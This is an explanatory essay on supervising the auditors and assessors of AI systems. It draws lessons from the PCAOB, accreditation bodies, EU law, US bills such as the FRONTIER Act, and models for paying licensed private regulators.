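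Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones and a few at random, and read the working papers for the hardest parts to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. An inspector who reads 50 of a firm's 1,000 audits, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of reading any particular one. But if a tenth of the audits are bad, the chance of missing all the bad ones is about 0.5%. Inspections are therefore much better at finding careless firms than at catching a single bad audit.

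The PCAOB publishes the failures it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can fine a firm, bar individual accountants or cancel a registration. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, went to KPMG's Dutch firm, where staff had shared answers to training exams. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on listed companies, so its inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect.

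Sarbanes-Oxley also limits the other services an auditor may sell to a client. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial software or value its assets, among other things. Most services that are still allowed need approval from the client's audit committee, which is made up of independent directors. The committee also hires the auditor and sets its fee, so the managers who prepared the accounts no longer choose who checks them.

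Similar rules for AI would stop an assessor from selling a guardrail to a supplier whose chatbot it tests. The rule about audit committees would be harder to copy, because many suppliers are young private companies with few or no independent directors. A large customer such as the bank could approve the supplier's choice of assessor in the committee's place.

### Whether inspections improve audits

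The most relevant study for AI concerns audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Like a management-system audit, an internal-control audit judges how a company runs its affairs. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox compared audit firms whose inspection reports showed different rates of deficiencies. After inspectors criticised more of a firm's internal-control audits, the firm told more of its clients that their controls were inadequate.

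DeFond and Lennox found that auditors gave more unfavorable opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time. This suggests that the extra warnings were deserved, and that auditors weren't just giving more of them to everyone out of fear. Audit fees also rose, as we would expect if auditors were doing more work.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whose governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect them. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in controls than those it could not. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse, but the result agrees with DeFond and Lennox's.

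Buyers seem to have contributed little to these improvements. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not move away from audit firms with worse inspection reports. If buyers of AI assurance behaved the same way, publishing inspection results would not be enough, and the supervisor would also need to impose penalties.

Inspections can also fail for years. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm with hundreds of listed clients, from auditing listed companies. According to the SEC, its staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm was registered with the PCAOB throughout. Delve's accuser says Delve's software invented the same kinds of documents, so registration alone would not protect the bank from reports based on fabricated documents.

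The PCAOB itself is under pressure. The House voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the measure. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to withdraw some quality-control rules, including one that would have required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also outlined an overhaul of inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August the PCAOB was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

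The PCAOB still enforces its rules. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reported in November that the board had created five specialist enforcement units. The same month, the board approved a 2027 budget of $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about an eighth less than its 2025 budget of roughly $400 million. A supervisor for AI assessors would face similar political risks, and studies of the PCAOB's early years can't show how well a smaller, gentler version will work.

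### Accreditation

Certification bodies have milder supervisors, called accreditation bodies. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. A certification body that wants to issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. The accreditation body examines its procedures and staff records and sends someone to watch its auditors at work. If it grants accreditation, it returns regularly and can suspend the accreditation.

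The general standard for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars them from selling advice on those systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These bodies must allow enough time for each audit and show that their auditors understand AI. The bank could not tell from a certificate whether the certification body had cut costs by sending an auditor who knows nothing about AI or by making the visit too short, and these requirements address both problems.

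Even an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides little information about a chatbot's answers. When the accreditation body watches an audit, everyone involved usually knows, and the auditor will probably be more careful that day. The accreditation body also charges fees to the certification bodies it supervises. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, so certification bodies can't shop for a lenient one, but in the United States several compete.

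A firm can also legally sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited, and accredited and unaccredited certificates can look much alike. The bank should check the certificate for an accreditation body's mark and look up the firm that issued it on the accreditation body's website.

### What European law requires of AI assessors

The EU AI Act requires supervision of the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider and the provider's competitors. It must not help design, market or use high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. A national authority checks these conditions and can withdraw the body's status. But the provider can usually choose any notified body, and it pays the fee.

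Few providers will need a notified body. The Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services such as credit. In seven of them, providers assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes remote facial recognition, providers may need a notified body, but they can assess themselves if they fully apply the official technical standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows those products' own rules, which often require an outside assessor.

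The bank's chatbot would probably not be high-risk if it only answered questions. An AI system that decided who deserved a loan would be high-risk, but its provider would still assess it alone. The Act's preamble justifies this by certifiers' limited experience with AI, and suggests that self-assessment could be a starting point. That is a fair reason for going slowly, since an incompetent outside assessor could be worse than none. But a provider has a strong interest in passing its own assessment, so this arrangement depends on national authorities checking products after they go on sale.

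Those checks will start later than planned because the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

European experience with medical devices suggests that stricter supervision is possible but slow. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the European Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers, and teams from several countries began to inspect the notified bodies together. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 in a few years. When stricter device rules arrived, the remaining bodies could not handle all the applications in time, and in 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines by several years. Strict supervision of AI assessors could cause a similar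 backlog.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further by requiring outside audits. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay a firm of their choice to audit them every year. The firm can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

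There is little evidence on the quality of these audits. Some of the first reports, published in late 2024, gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor may have good reason not to prejudge a legal case, but readers learned least about the areas where the Commission suspected a problem. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened before any of the audits appeared. Nobody routinely repeats a sample of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so an outsider can't tell whether a favourable opinion reflects a well-run platform or a lenient auditor.

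### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it sets out. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

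The last layer resembles the audit committee in Sarbanes-Oxley and could matter a great deal, because managers may not pass on findings about problems they are responsible for. But the accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies may decide what their own auditors look for.

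In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different rigour. She would require assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, and have someone else review the quality of their work.

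Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Her firm would gain from a rule requiring developers to hire assessors with qualifications like its own. Such a rule could exclude a nonprofit like METR, which has technical expertise but is not an accountancy firm. Her criticism still holds, because Accenture has extensive commercial ties to Anthropic and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, would not clearly stop Anthropic from counting Accenture as its independent evaluator.

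### Licensed private regulators

Some researchers and legislators would license the assessors and give them a larger role. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the results they want and let private regulators work out how to achieve them. A government might decide, for example, that banking chatbots may give no more than one harmful answer in 10,000. Every supplier would have to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator. These regulators would devise their own rules and tests and compete for clients, while the government measured how often their clients' chatbots gave harmful answers.

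This differs from ordinary certification because the government judges private regulators by results and can take away their licences. It could also help regulation keep up with AI, since a private regulator can change a test in a week, while a legislature may need years. Hadfield and Clark argue that competition would push regulators to find cheaper and better methods. A supplier would prefer a regulator that met the target with less paperwork.

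California's SB 813 originally proposed something close to this idea, in which state-approved private organisations would certify AI developers. But the version the governor signed in September 2026 provides only for voluntary audits.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have required large AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a federal centre for AI standards, twice a year. It covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

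Licence applicants would have had to show their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding and submit their testing methods for approval. The centre's director could have ordered an extra audit to reproduce an earlier one's findings, allowing rechecks like those in Gujarat. Verifiers would have lost their licences if models they had approved turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The draft defined protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweighed that risk.

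This is much harder to measure than a chatbot's error rate. Suppose a verifier approves five models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in three years is 0.99^15, or 86%. The government would therefore usually see no bad results from a careless verifier and would have to judge it by its methods. Hadfield and Clark's proposal works best where harm is frequent enough to count, but Congress was considering it for catastrophes that may never happen.

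The draft would also have protected licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the families of those who died, could have sued, and they would have had to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without such protection, verifiers might have refused the work, as the rating agencies did in 2010. But a verifier that can't be sued for carelessness has little to lose except its licence and reputation, so holding it to account depends mainly on the government's willingness to revoke the licence. The licensing scheme would also have expired after three years.

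In July, Obernolte turned the part on advanced models into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has two tiers. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. They would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was adequate.

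The bill improves on the June draft in two ways. A licensed verifier would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not demand changes to the final report before officials saw it. A verifier could also keep its licence after a model failed if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer ignored. Under the draft, a verifier risked losing its licence whether it had reported a fault or hidden it, so the bill gives verifiers a stronger reason to report faults.

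Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late because the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The objection about independence is at least partly right, since the developer would still select its verifier.

The bill is not law. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

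### What keeps a private regulator vigilant

If a developer can choose among licensed regulators, it may choose the most lenient one. Each regulator then has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. The government is supposed to stop standards from falling this way, but it may rely on the same small group of experts and come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han examined how the government should pay private regulators. Their model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whatever strategies earn the most. They found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail, because companies learn how careful each regulator is. A company with a careful regulator behaves safely, so that regulator has no one to catch and earns no bounties.

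One recommendation is to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when the government finds that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. An example with invented figures shows how this differs from paying a bounty. A careful regulator spends an extra £30,000 on each client, and its clients behave safely because they expect it to catch unsafe behaviour. A lenient regulator's clients are all unsafe, and it catches a fifth of them. Both the bounty and the default payment are £100,000.

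| Payment scheme | Careful regulator earns per client | Lenient regulator earns per client |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe client caught | −£30,000 | £20,000 |
| Default payment, government finds half of all misses | £70,000 | £60,000 |
| Default payment, government finds a quarter of all misses | £70,000 | £80,000 |

The lenient regulator earns more under the bounty. The default payment reverses this only if the government finds more than 37.5% of the missed problems. The government therefore still has to check AI systems itself, and it has to check enough of them, well enough, to know when a private regulator should have found a problem.

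The table also leaves out the fees that developers pay. If lenient regulators attracted more clients, the government would need to detect more misses or pay more to compensate. The penalty also works only if the government is willing to use it. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four accountancy firms could audit the largest multinational companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping wealthy clients evade tax, American prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because a conviction might have destroyed it. A country with only two licensed verifiers of advanced models would find it just as hard to revoke either firm's licence.

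### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors of companies developing the most advanced AI. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Compared with a regulatory market, this arrangement gives auditors less freedom to write the rules and relies less on measuring results. It would suit catastrophic risks better, because an inspector can check whether an auditor tested what it claimed to, even when no disaster has occurred.

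They would also use standard contract terms to prevent assessor shopping, and require people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The PCAOB's experience suggests that a levy should also fund the supervisor, instead of fees from the auditors. It also suggests that the supervisor should publish quality-control failures without waiting a year, since an AI model may be obsolete by then.

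A separate problem is that two audits with the same name can involve very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and reports mainly on a particular system. This roughly matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

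At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. That would require ways to confirm, for instance, that the company had shown the auditor all its models and computing records. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically possible yet, so nobody can certify that a developer is not hiding something important.

Specifying AAL-2 in the White House accord would have answered part of Desai's objection. But a level describes how much an auditor could check, and a lenient auditor with excellent access could still disregard what it found. A developer might also advertise its level as though it were a safety score. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold, such as after a major change to the model. That would also help the bank, which otherwise learns only by chance that a report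 describes an older chatbot.

### Assessment by government

A government could instead do the assessments itself. Its staff would not depend on the developer for business, and the developer could not replace them with more lenient assessors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American oversight systems to see when governments choose this. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm and the rules were costly to verify. In aviation, the government helps design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For security checks on radio devices, private firms gather and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the firms.

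By this reasoning, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit companies' governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. Assessing the bank's chatbot would fall to these firms.

The study describes what governments do, but it didn't measure whether the results were good. A government assessor with too few experts may also end up relying on the company it is supposed to check. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

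Government assessors also need a legal right of access to models, because without one a developer can stop cooperating. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. The developer doesn't choose the experts. This arrangement is the clearest departure from client-pays in current AI law, although it applies only when the Commission opens an evaluation. A government may still have reasons to go easy on a developer, such as wanting it to beat foreign rivals.

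### Small firms and scarce staff

Much of the cost of supervision is the same for a small company as for a large one. A £40,000 assessment is 4% of yearly sales for a start-up that sells £1 million of software, but only 0.04% for a company a hundred times larger. Desai warns that smaller firms might be unable to take part. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem by exempting them, and the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small companies. Exemptions make sense for catastrophic risk, since training the most advanced models is expensive, but less sense for a chatbot, because a small supplier's mistake can cost a customer as much as a large supplier's.

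Small assessors would suffer too. More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing American listed companies between 2001 and 2008, largely because of Sarbanes-Oxley, according to DeFond and Lennox's earlier study, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011). The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their clients moved to stricter auditors. Losing small assessors may therefore be partly beneficial, provided enough remain to give buyers a choice. But many of the technical specialists in AI assurance are small firms, so the rules could drive out some of the best assessors along with the worst.

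The shortage of qualified people limits every arrangement. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. If six developers each needed 25 full-time assessors, that would take up 150 of the few hundred people whom nonprofits and government institutes now employ on this work. A supervisor would need to recruit from the same group, and AI companies can usually offer these people higher pay.

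Training would help, but buyers also need a way to recognise who is qualified. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends an agreed list of skills, professional standards, regular tests of competence and public registers of assessors. The bodies that keep the registers would investigate complaints and publish disciplinary outcomes. The nonprofit would also require assessors to carry professional insurance once insurers offer it. A register would be cheap to start and would let the bank reject an assessor whom others had already disciplined. But a body that admitted everyone who paid its membership fee would be as lenient as the assessors it was supposed to screen out, so somebody would have to inspect the members' work before buyers relied on the list.
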